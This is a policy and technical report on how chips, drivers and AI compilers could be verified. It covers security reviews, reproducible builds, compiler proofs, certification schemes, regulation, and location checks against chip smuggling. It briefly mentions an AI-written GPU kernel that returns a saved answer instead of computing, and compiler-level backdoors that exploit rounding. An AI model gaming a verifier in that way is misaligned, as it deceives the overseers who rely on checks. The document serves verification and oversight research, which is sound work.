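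The framework also requires reviewers to describe sensitive functions, including remote management and "command and control". This could be especially useful to a verifier, because a remote off switch that works as intended would not count as a vulnerability. The public may learn much less. The published short report must summarise the scope, identify the firmware by its hash, and list the vulnerabilities with severity scores. The detailed report goes to the vendor, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Nothing is published unless the vendor asks, and the vendor can delay publication, typically for up to 90 days, while it fixes a problem.

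Kondziela and colleagues stress that nobody passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review. A published report shows that an approved firm examined the firmware and lists any remaining vulnerabilities. Yet the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* promises an "approved" designation, a logo and a marketplace listing once the reviewer submits its report, and buyers could easily mistake these for a certificate. S.A.F.E.'s rule for updates is stricter than Khronos's carry-over rule. Every production version needs a review, though for a new version the reviewer concentrates on the changes.

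In January 2026, OCP added a set of security requirements called S.O.L.I.D. *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) states that customers must be able to configure GPUs and other shared devices so that they don't leak data between users. Products must also offer an easy way to erase all user data between uses. In 2024, Trail of Bits could not find written isolation rules like these for GPUs. The new requirements still leave the choice of tests to the reviewer.

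S.O.L.I.D. also requires a published S.A.F.E. report, but a product can still have known vulnerabilities. Buyers decide case by case whether to accept them. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway, according to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes one company's review service.

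AMD's MI300X is the clearest example of an AI chip in the programme. A Microsoft blog post, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype a published short report, for the MI300X product line. The MI300X was also affected by LeftoverLocals, which became public three months later. Reviewers examine firmware within an agreed scope, which may not have included clearing the GPU's local memory between programs.

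Reviewers have also examined Caliptra, an open-source security component that chip makers can build into their processors to check and measure firmware. According to NCC Group (2023), two consultants spent 30 person-days on it, and its developers fixed every problem in the report. Caliptra is small enough to examine seriously in that time. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read 48,000 lines of code in 30 eight-hour days. AMD's GPU driver for Linux has millions of lines, although many are automatically generated lists. S.A.F.E. also concentrates on firmware, so a review may not cover the driver, the AI compiler or the inference runtime.

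### From reviewed source to shipped binary

A chip runs a binary, which a compiler produces from source code, and that binary may not match the source code reviewers see. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds replaced a source file while the company's build system was running, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the resulting update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A review of the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. A dishonest vendor could similarly show reviewers clean code and ship a different binary.

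The hash in a S.A.F.E. report identifies the binary but doesn't prove that it came from the reviewed source. A reproducible build can establish this, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets an identical file. The reviewer builds the firmware independently and compares hashes. To make a build reproducible, vendors have to remove accidental differences, since build tools often record the time, folder names or the order in which they read the files. Developers of the Linux distribution Debian have made most of its packages reproducible.

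Only the vendor can sign its firmware, so a reviewer who rebuilds the firmware from source leaves the signature out when comparing the result with the shipped version. The source can stay confidential if a reviewer both parties trust does the rebuilding and publishes the hash. The S.A.F.E. framework doesn't require a reproducible build, and without one the public has to trust that the vendor built the shipped firmware from the code it showed the reviewer.

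The compiler can also introduce the fault. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a back door into a login program and adds the code that does this to new copies of itself, even though neither program's source contains the malicious code. Rebuilding with the same compiler would reproduce the back door.

David Wheeler later developed a check that uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the build is reproducible, the final file should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. If it doesn't, something other than the source code has influenced one of the files.

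A vendor could still sign a special version for one customer or country. This is harder if the vendor records the hash of every release in a public log that nobody can secretly edit, and customers reject firmware that isn't in it. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI models for its phones and computers. It logs the software and publishes it for researchers to examine, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software is in the log. To attack one user with a malicious release, Apple would have to log it publicly. OCP's S.O.L.I.D. requirements describe a log of signed firmware only as "preferable".

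### Two ways to prove a compilation correct

A proof can cover every possible input, which no test can do. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, comes with a computer-checked proof that whenever it successfully compiles a program, the resulting code does only what the source program allows. This approach is called verified compilation, and it differs from the qualification of compilers for aircraft and cars, which relies mainly on tests and documentation.

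In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs, including some in the widely used GCC and LLVM. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong code from the proved parts of the CompCert compiler, though they did find errors in parts the proof did not cover. But CompCert took several years of specialist work, and its developers must update the proof whenever they change the proved code.

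Translation validation requires less work than proving a whole compiler correct because it checks one compilation at a time. Suppose a program contains the instruction "stop if |x| is less than 0", and the compiler deletes it because an absolute value can't be negative. A validator converts the original and compiled versions into formulas, then uses a solver to look for any x that makes them behave differently.

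In this case such an x exists. A 32-bit integer ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the smallest number has no positive counterpart. If the language lets numbers wrap around when they get too large, the absolute value of −2,147,483,648 is still −2,147,483,648. On this input, the original program would stop and the compiled one would continue. The solver finds the input, and the validator rejects the compilation. A million random tests would have only about a 0.02% chance of finding it. If the solver had shown that no such x existed, the verifier would have had a proof for this compilation.

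Translation validation suits a verifier who distrusts the compiler's vendor, because the verifier has to trust the validator, the solver and the formal descriptions of the source and target languages, but not the compiler. A secret trigger doesn't protect the vendor, because the solver searches for any input that makes the compiled program behave differently from the source. Alive2 is a validator for LLVM, which is part of many GPU compilers. It had found 47 new bugs by 2021, even though it checks loops only up to a limited number of iterations.

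Proofs can also cover isolation. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, proved that it keeps programs from reading each other's data except through permitted channels. Later work used translation validation to show that the binary matched the proved source, so users needn't trust the compiler. The proof doesn't cover leaks through timing, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as described. A GPU that left one user's data in local memory could break a similar proof's assumptions even if the proof's logic were correct.

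### Proofs for AI compilers

Rounding makes AI compilers harder to prove correct. A validator that assumes exact arithmetic would catch a missing layer or an array read in the wrong order. But it would accept the simplification in Chen and colleagues' toy example, which can change the last digits of a result, and it would miss the backdoors that Chen, Möller and their colleagues built from rounding differences. A validator that models every rounding step could catch those backdoors, but it would also reject many of the optimisations that make models fast.

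Researchers have so far proved parts of the compilation process correct. MLIR-TV (2022) is a validator for MLIR, a framework that many AI compilers use. Its developers split small image and text models into pieces and checked high-level changes to them, using an approximate description of floating-point arithmetic.

TensorRight (2025) proved correct 115 of 175 rules that XLA uses to simplify calculations, for arrays of any size. The proofs cover the rules but not the code that applies them, so a programming mistake in XLA could still produce wrong results. The rules also leave out parts of the compiler, such as the approximate top-k routine that caused Anthropic's trouble.

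TrainVerify, a tool from 2025, checks that a plan for splitting a model's training across many chips is mathematically equivalent to the original calculation. Its developers have applied it to models as large as DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters). VOLTA, also from 2025, compares individual GPU kernels and has verified matrix multiplications and several kinds of attention, including kernels optimised by language models. Such a check could expose an AI-written kernel that returned a saved answer instead of computing it.

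No published proof appears to cover a complete production AI compiler from model file to machine code. Nvidia's closed-source ptxas, which produces the final machine code for its GPUs, is a particular obstacle. Outsiders can't prove ptxas correct without its source code. They could try to validate its output, but they would need a precise description of Nvidia's machine code, which the company documents only briefly.

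AI systems are making proofs much easier to write. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan then fuzzed the result and found no memory errors in the proved code, but did find one in the Lean runtime it runs on and a separate fault in a file-reading routine that the proof did not cover.

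An AI-written proof about a driver would have the same limitation if the firmware beneath it remained unproved. Somebody must also check that the theorem covers the property that matters. A proof that a compiler preserves results in exact arithmetic could be correct without showing whether rounding weakens a model's refusals. As proofs become easier to produce, the lack of an agreed specification for fidelity may become a bigger obstacle than the proving itself.

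### Drivers from outside the chip maker

A verifier who can't inspect a vendor's driver may be able to replace it. Mesa's open-source drivers are the main alternative for graphics, and they can become conformant without the chip maker's permission. Vetter (2019), in *Update on Khronos conformance submissions*, told Mesa's developers that they could submit any open driver that passed the tests, even if the hardware vendor had submitted nothing.

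These drivers replace different amounts of vendor code. The table covers five that have passed Khronos's Vulkan tests on at least some hardware.

| Driver | Hardware | Vendor code that remains beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| NVK | Nvidia GPUs | Closed firmware, including the program that manages the GPU |
| RADV | AMD GPUs | AMD's open-source kernel driver and closed firmware |
| Turnip | Qualcomm Adreno GPUs | Closed firmware |
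| Honeykrisp | Apple GPUs under Linux | Apple's closed firmware |
| KosmicKrisp | Apple GPUs under macOS | Apple's Metal driver, shader compiler, kernel driver and firmware |

KosmicKrisp gives the verifier the least independence from the vendor. It only translates Vulkan commands into Metal ones and relies on Apple's software for everything else. Honeykrisp communicates with the GPU through an open kernel driver, so it replaces much more of Apple's code, but it still needs Apple's firmware.

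Firmware is difficult to replace because many chips run only firmware the manufacturer has signed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which explores ways to add a guarantee processor to AI hardware, treats this as a security advantage over ordinary software, which users can easily modify. The same restriction prevents an independent driver developer from removing a back door from the firmware. On Nvidia's GPUs, the firmware handles start-up and resource management, so it retains a lot of control whichever driver the customer chooses.

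Independent drivers have testing problems too. The Igalia developer who worked on Turnip recalls that Mesa's automatic checks ran only every third Vulkan test because the project had too few devices. The developer had to fix one fault twice because the checks had skipped the test for it. The checks also covered only some generations of the GPU, so a test could pass on those and fail on a newer one.

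The Turnip driver nearly ended up treating conformance tests differently from games by accident. Adreno GPUs can draw a picture in small tiles held in fast memory, or draw directly to main memory. The developer experimented with letting the driver choose the faster method for each job. Almost every Khronos conformance test draws only one or a few things, so the driver chose direct drawing for those tests, while games would use both methods. The tests would therefore have left the tiling code almost untested. LunarG was still testing its KosmicKrisp driver with real games and computing software after it had passed the conformance suite, because applications may depend on behaviour the suite doesn't cover.

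A second driver is useful to a verifier mainly because its results can be compared with the first's. RADV can use a shader compiler written for Mesa instead of AMD's, so a back door in AMD's compiler would not affect it. If a model gave clearly different answers with the two drivers, one of the drivers would probably have a fault. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the drivers share a chip and its firmware, and their developers can make similar mistakes. Mesa's AMD driver also leaked local memory, despite containing code meant to wipe it.

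Most AI services depend on CUDA or ROCm, so few could switch to these drivers today, although the llama.cpp runtime can run language models through Vulkan. Much of ROCm is open source, so a verifier can read and build a large part of AMD's stack without a replacement driver. Nvidia has published its kernel driver's source, but the CUDA runtime, the user-mode driver and ptxas are still closed. An independent Vulkan driver doesn't replace them for programs written for CUDA.

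## Do security and functional-safety certificates reach further than graphics badges?

Few AI services could replace their vendor's driver today, so a verifier may ask whether a stricter certificate could cover it. Governments run certification schemes for security products, in which a laboratory tests the product and often reads its source code. Makers of cars and aircraft follow functional-safety standards, which aim to prevent accidents caused by faulty electronics and software. Both kinds of scheme examine the code much more closely than Khronos does. But their designers had in mind products that change slowly and vendors that make honest mistakes.

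### How the United States validates cryptography

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and generates keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), US federal agencies must treat data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted. A vendor without a certificate therefore loses most federal customers for its encryption, a much heavier penalty than losing the Vulkan logo.

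The programme tests the algorithms separately from the rest of the module. The tester tells a NIST server which algorithms and key sizes the product supports. The server generates new random inputs, called test vectors, and the tester runs them through the product and uploads the results for checking. For AES, the most widely used cipher, one test runs 100,000 encryptions in a chain, feeding each result into the next, so a single mistake almost certainly changes the final result.

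A vendor can't store the right answers in advance, because the inputs don't exist until the test begins. AES also has exactly one correct output for each input and key, so nobody has to choose a tolerance. The test would still almost certainly miss a back door that responded to only one secret 128-bit input.

A private laboratory tests the module as a whole. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, but the government accredits it. The laboratory checks a list of statements that must be true of the module, and for each one the rules specify what the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, lists a source code review among the steps even for the lowest of the four security levels, so the laboratory sees far more than a Khronos reviewer. However, the vendor supplies the module and may prepare it for testing at its own site,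 so a dishonest vendor could present a specially prepared unit.

NIST and its Canadian partner review the testing laboratory's report before they issue a certificate. They also keep a record of each laboratory's errors. A laboratory can receive five penalty points if a module it tested is found to have a security flaw, or if a submission deliberately misrepresents a module. At 12 points within two years, the programme recommends suspending the laboratory's accreditation. Inspectors can also visit laboratories without warning.

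A FIPS 140-3 certificate names the version and configuration that the laboratory tested. If the vendor changes less than 30% of the security features, it can submit an update instead of starting again, but the update joins the same queue as new modules. Several hardware models can share one certificate if they are similar enough, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* lists regression tests for the permitted kinds of difference. Khronos leaves more of the decisions about changes and similar models to the vendor.

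The programme's main weakness is that it is slow. A review can run for up to 24 months before the programme drops the module. Lawlor's timeline for a level 1 module includes a stretch of about 13 to 15 months. Kent, Fussell and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that the reviewers have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases. NIST responded with interim certificates, which last two years and follow a less rigorous review, according to the testing firm atsec's *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024). NIST is also trying to automate the process, which it described as heavily manual (NIST, 2025). A scheme this slow could not have examined the changes behind Anthropic's faulty releases of 2025 before they reached users.

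A certificate can also have too narrow a scope. In January 2010, the German security company SySS showed how to open encrypted USB sticks from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The sticks held certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, and encrypted data correctly. But a program on the user's PC checked the password and unlocked the stick with a message that was always the same. SySS wrote a tool that sent this message whatever the user typed. NIST initially attributed the flaw to the PC software, which was outside the certified module. An AI accelerator could have the same problem if its certificate covered the encryption hardware but not the driver that controls it.

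Even the self-tests that the standard requires can weaken a device's security. In 2019 Yubico replaced some of its FIPS-certified security keys because data left over from the start-up self-tests had made the first random numbers partly predictable.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products of almost any kind. The vendor writes a security target, a document that sets out the threats the product should resist and the functions that resist them. For many types of product, this document has to follow a government-approved template. A licensed laboratory, paid by the vendor, evaluates the product against the security target, and a national agency such as Germany's BSI certifies the result. A GPU maker could include isolation between users in its security target or leave it out, and a buyer who looked only at the certificate might not notice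 the omission.

The laboratory's access depends on the evaluation assurance level, which runs from EAL1 to EAL7. At the lowest levels, evaluators work mainly from descriptions of the product's interfaces, the user guidance and their own tests. From EAL3 they also check security at the developer's sites, and at EAL4 they start to examine source code, usually a sample. EAL7 requires a formal mathematical description of the design. The US scheme has largely replaced the levels with templates, and its evaluations don't normally include source code.

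Evaluations at EAL4 or above often take more than a year, while the US scheme aims for about six months. When a vendor makes a small change, it writes an analysis of the effects, and the agency can extend the certificate without another full evaluation. Major changes need a new evaluation. The European Union has run its own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, since 2025. EUCC certificates normally last no more than five years, vendors must watch for new vulnerabilities, and national authorities check a sample of certificates every year.

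Chips from the German manufacturer Infineon show what such evaluations can miss. In 2017 a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a flaw, known as ROCA, in the library that generated encryption keys on these chips. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it. To find primes quickly on a slow chip, Infineon's library considered only numbers of the form

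p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is a fixed product of small primes. So few primes fit this pattern that an attacker could calculate the secret primes from the public key. For a 2,048-bit key, a common size, the attack would have cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. Estonia suspended the certificates on roughly 760,000 identity cards.

Some of the affected products had certificates above EAL4, so evaluators had access to the design and source code. Functional tests would have found nothing wrong, since a weak key encrypts and signs correctly. The researchers discovered the pattern without the source code, by studying the statistics of many keys. Infineon's library had another flaw that went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 evaluations, until the French company NinjaLab announced it in 2024. An attacker needs physical access to the device to exploit this second flaw.

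### Compilers for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 is the main functional-safety standard for electronics in cars. Carmakers grade each safety requirement from ASIL A to ASIL D by how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily someone could avoid the harm. Steering and braking functions are often ASIL D, the strictest grade.

A compiler is a development tool and doesn't end up in the car, so the carmaker has to decide how much it needs to trust the compiler. It first considers whether an error in the compiler could introduce or hide a fault in the product. If so, it estimates how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch the error. High confidence that it will gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything lower gives TCL3. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

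Suppose a carmaker uses an AI compiler to prepare a pedestrian detector. A compiler error could easily reach the car. But if engineers run the compiled detector on many road scenes and compare its predictions with the original model's, they may argue that they would notice such an error and so don't need to qualify the compiler. This argument holds only if the tests can expose such errors. Chen and colleagues found changed predictions by searching for them, but random inputs exposed none of these changes.

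At TCL2 or TCL3, the standard accepts four kinds of evidence: a good record in earlier use, an assessment of how the tool's maker developed it, tests of the tool against its requirements, and development under a safety standard. For ASIL D, it favours the last two. Compiler companies often sell a qualification kit with a test suite, a list of known bugs and advice on avoiding them. Assessors such as Germany's TÜV SÜD also certify tools.

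DO-330, the equivalent standard for aviation tools, has five levels. A tool that could insert an error into the most critical flight software needs the strictest level, TQL-1, while one that could only fail to detect an error usually needs TQL-5. The evidence requirements at TQL-1 are almost as demanding as those for the flight software itself, and include the tool's requirements, design, source code and test results, with tests that exercise each condition in the code.

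An aircraft maker has to qualify a tool only if it relies on the tool's output without checking it. Aircraft makers therefore rarely qualify their compilers and instead test the compiled program. For the most critical software, they also examine any machine code that they can't trace back to the source. This approach would suit a verifier that distrusts a compiler's vendor, although flight software is much smaller than an AI stack and changes less often.

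ISO 26262 also covers random hardware failures. For an ASIL D function, the usual target is fewer than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours. If one chip in a thousand silently corrupts data, as Mitra and colleagues estimated, and each chip runs continuously for five years, the rate is about 23 failures per billion hours. The comparison is rough because many wrong results would not endanger anyone, but a data-centre accelerator without extra checks could well miss the target. To catch such errors, car chips often run the same program on two cores and compare the results.

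Nvidia already works to this standard in its automotive business. In January 2025 it announced that DriveOS 6.0, its operating system for car computers, conformed to ASIL D, pending release of the certificate. Nvidia is not known to have a comparable certificate for its data-centre drivers.

### Safety standards for machine learning

The older standards assume that engineers can write down what a program should do, which is difficult for a trained model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 for AI in cars. It covers training data, testing and monitoring after sale, and has a clause on confidence in AI frameworks and development tools. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and companies can follow it without an outside certificate.

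In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for models that no longer learn once they are in service. Under the drafts, developers must describe the trained model precisely, and the version in the aircraft must reproduce it, either exactly or within stated limits.

The ONNX safety profile could help provide that description, and is probably the most direct attempt to write the public specification that fidelity tests lack. Its working group, led by engineers from Airbus and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, is rewriting the definitions of ONNX operations to remove ambiguities, restricting some options and adding formal definitions that can serve as the basis for reference code. The group has concentrated on operations that embedded systems need, so the profile may not cover a large language model for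 some time.

Vulkan SC, which Khronos released in 2022, makes the software easier to check. An ordinary Vulkan driver compiles shaders on the user's machine, sometimes while a program is running. With Vulkan SC, developers compile them in advance, so the finished product needs no shader compiler and a tester can examine the exact machine code it will run. Programs also reserve most of their memory at the start, and the driver reports faults through a standard function. Vendors still run Khronos's Vulkan SC conformance tests themselves, so a carmaker needs separate evidence that the driver is safe.

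### What the schemes assume about the vendor

All these schemes are designed to address vendors' mistakes, and the security schemes also address attacks by outsiders. None treats the vendor as the likely attacker. A laboratory that reads the source code might find a back door the vendor hid there, but the vendor supplies the sample and the design documents and explains them to the evaluators. Functional-safety standards mostly deal with design errors and random hardware failures, and a deliberate trigger is neither. Carmakers use a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for cybersecurity.

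Even aviation regulators, which are among the strictest, depend on companies to be candid. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Because of the deception, training materials for airline pilots left out MCAS. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

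A back door may even be part of the specification. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output, and documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted this weakness. NIST withdrew its approval in 2014. A product that followed the specification perfectly would have passed every test vector and still contained the weakness.

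### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU, including chips and drivers. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must protect the confidentiality of data, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and choose secure default settings. They must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

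These rules are most useful for isolation. AMD's mitigation for LeftoverLocals is off by default, and a vendor that made the same choice for a new product in 2028 would probably have to justify it. The act doesn't require a model to give the same answers on every chip, and it doesn't cover most stand-alone cloud services.

Most manufacturers can assess their own products under the act. The rules are stricter for processors with security functions, which may include some AI accelerators. Their manufacturers need an outside assessor unless they follow approved European standards. Authorities can demand internal design documents, order a recall and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

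The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and models, so it affects chips only indirectly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, must document the hardware the system is meant to run on. Companies that supply tools or components for such a system, except most open-source suppliers, must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. A provider could use this rule to ask a compiler vendor for test results, but the act doesn't specify which tests the vendor should have run.

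### The White House accord

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everything. The controls should monitor what the models can do, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and keep the models from hacking into other systems.

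The audit doesn't appear to cover chips or drivers, even for Nvidia, which develops AI models as well as GPUs. A White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety", and none of the commitments that Mascellino lists mentions hardware, drivers or compilers. An auditor might examine an inference runtime to check whether the monitoring of a deployed model works, but these commitments don't oblige Nvidia to show anyone its driver's source code.

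The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may carry out the audits or how independent the auditors must be. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap could matter because a firm could assess controls it had helped design. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord.

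The table compares the main schemes, with Khronos's process as a baseline.

| Scheme | Who tests | Access to code | Checks after sale | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulkan and Vulkan SC | Vendor, with review by competitors | None required | No routine checks | Loss of the name and logo |
| FIPS 140-3 | Accredited laboratory, with government review | Source code and design documents | Review of changed versions | Loss of certificate and federal sales |
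| Common Criteria | Licensed laboratory, with review by a national agency | Source code from EAL4 | Under EUCC, vulnerability monitoring and annual sampling | Loss of certificate |
| ISO 26262 | Developer, often with an independent assessor | As the developer and assessor agree | Monitoring by the manufacturer | None in the standard, but regulators can order recalls |
| DO-330, within aircraft certification | Aircraft maker or tool supplier, with oversight by the regulator | Tool's source code and design records at the stricter levels | Mandatory reporting of safety problems | Refusal of certification or grounding |
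| Cyber Resilience Act | Usually the manufacturer | Authorities can demand internal documents | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and inspections by authorities | Recalls and fines |
| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | Not specified | Monitoring of models, with no published audit schedule | None announced |

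## Can tests verify functions that report on or restrict a chip's owner?

Security and safety certificates mainly protect the buyer, who wants the product to work. But if a function reports on a chip's owner or restricts what they can do, the owner may want it to fail. For example, someone who has smuggled a chip into China would want its location check to report another country. The smuggler also has physical access to the chip, months to study it, and perhaps spare chips to damage while experimenting.

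The vendor may not mind much if the function fails. Nvidia earns as much from a chip that reaches a forbidden customer through a middleman as from any other. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that the company prospered without knowing where its chips ended up. A foreign government has the hardest task, because it may need to check chips operated by its rival and designed by a company under the rival's laws.

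O'Gara and colleagues discussed three functions of this kind: location checks, metering of computation, and licences that a chip needs to keep working. A laboratory can test a meter's accuracy quite easily. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or about 1.1 trillion, so the tester knows how much the count should rise. If an agreement capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, a meter that read 10% low would let a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ pass. It is much harder to show that no owner can reset the meter or move part of the job to chips that don't have one.

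To test an enforced limit, a tester can let the chip's licence expire, offer it a forged licence or one meant for a different chip, or set its clock back, and see whether the chip stops. But the tester can't try every way around the limit.

### How a delay limits distance

Location checks are the closest of the three to wide use. GPS is a poor basis for them because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and an owner can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The main alternative uses "landmark" servers at known places, which send the chip a message and time the reply.

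No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

d ≤ ct/2,

where c is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Each millisecond of delay therefore allows at most 150 kilometres. Signals in ordinary optical fibre cover only about two-thirds of that distance, but a careful verifier uses the higher figure because radio links are faster than fibre.

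Suppose an export licence places a chip in Singapore, and a landmark server there gets a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 600 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Washington think tank IAPS, this makes the method harder to fool than GPS, though it is less precise.

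A slow reply sets only a loose limit on how far the chip could be from the landmark. If network congestion raised the delay to 20 milliseconds, the limit would grow to 3,000 kilometres and no longer exclude Shenzhen, even if the chip had never left Singapore. The landmark can reduce the effect of congestion by sending many messages and keeping the fastest reply, but that may not be enough near a border. Hanoi is within 150 kilometres of China, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark in less than a millisecond for the test to rule out every site on the Chinese side.

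The calculation also applies only to the device that sent the reply, so each chip needs a secret key to sign its replies, like the key Nvidia's GPUs use for attestation. If the owner copied the key onto a computer in Singapore, that computer could reply to the landmark while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public assessment of such checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen wrote in September 2026 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They judged each method by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They rated timed messages above other electronic ways of locating a chip, and above inventory software, video inspections and having owners post chips in for examination. Only physical inspection was comparably good, and it costs more as the number of chips grows. They recommend a central system of timed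 messages, with inspectors to follow up its leads.

They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial". In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The messages would cost little, since checking a million chips once a day takes only about 12 messages a second. Following up failures would cost more. If one chip in a thousand failed to reply on a given day because of a repair or a network fault, officials would have 1,000 cases to investigate, most of them false alarms.

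CSET believes the shortcomings of location checks have had too little attention. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026), citing a Tech Times report, gives CSET's figure for their accuracy as about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. The method also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet would not trigger an alarm. If the owner of a smuggled chip keeps it offline, it never replies, so the verifier can suspect a problem but can't tell where the chip is.

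CSET still concluded that the checks would help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. The scale of smuggling supports that conclusion. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

CSET's most useful recommendations for a verifier are about who runs the system. One body should be responsible for knowing where every chip is meant to be, even after several resales. A third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, should run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. CSET recommends this to avoid conflicts of interest. A vendor that ran the landmarks could lose sales by reporting a large customer, and an operator that ran them could invent the delays. For a check between rival states, though, a contractor certified by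 one of their governments would hardly count as neutral.

### A specification and what a test could settle

The table gives a short specification for a check based on timed messages, with figures chosen for illustration.

| Clause | What a test could settle |
|---|---|
| 1. The chip signs a random number that the landmark has just created. | Yes. The tester checks the signature and confirms that the landmark rejects an old reply. |
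| 2. The chip replies within 0.5 milliseconds of receiving the message. | Yes, for the chip and firmware tested. |
| 3. The landmark never reports a maximum distance smaller than the true one. | Mostly. The tester places chips at known distances and adds delays. The physics covers other cases if clause 4 holds. |
| 4. Nobody can copy the key or use it away from the chip. | No. An unsuccessful attack shows only that this attacker failed in the time available. |
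| 5. The system raises an alert after seven days without a reply. | Yes. The tester disconnects a chip. |
| 6. The function sends out nothing except the signed reply. | No. The tester can record ordinary traffic, but a secret signal might trigger more. |
| 7. The function can't slow the chip or switch it off. | No. The tester can only confirm that the chip keeps working in the situations tried. |
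| 8. The chip refuses firmware that lacks the function, including older versions. | Partly. The tester can try known versions, but the vendor can sign a new one. |
| 9. The central register lists every chip sold. | No. An auditor has to compare it with factory and sales records. |

The clauses that a test can settle describe how the function works when nobody interferes. Clauses 4 and 8 determine whether the function withstands attack by a hostile owner, while clauses 6 and 7 protect an honest owner from the vendor or its government. Checking these four requires code review, physical attacks by specialists and, where possible, proofs.

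Location checks have an advantage over an ordinary certificate because the landmarks test every chip in the field every day, on whatever firmware it has. The vendor's software also gains less by recognising the test, because it can't make a signal arrive sooner. A vendor could still help an owner cheat by giving a second device the same key.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

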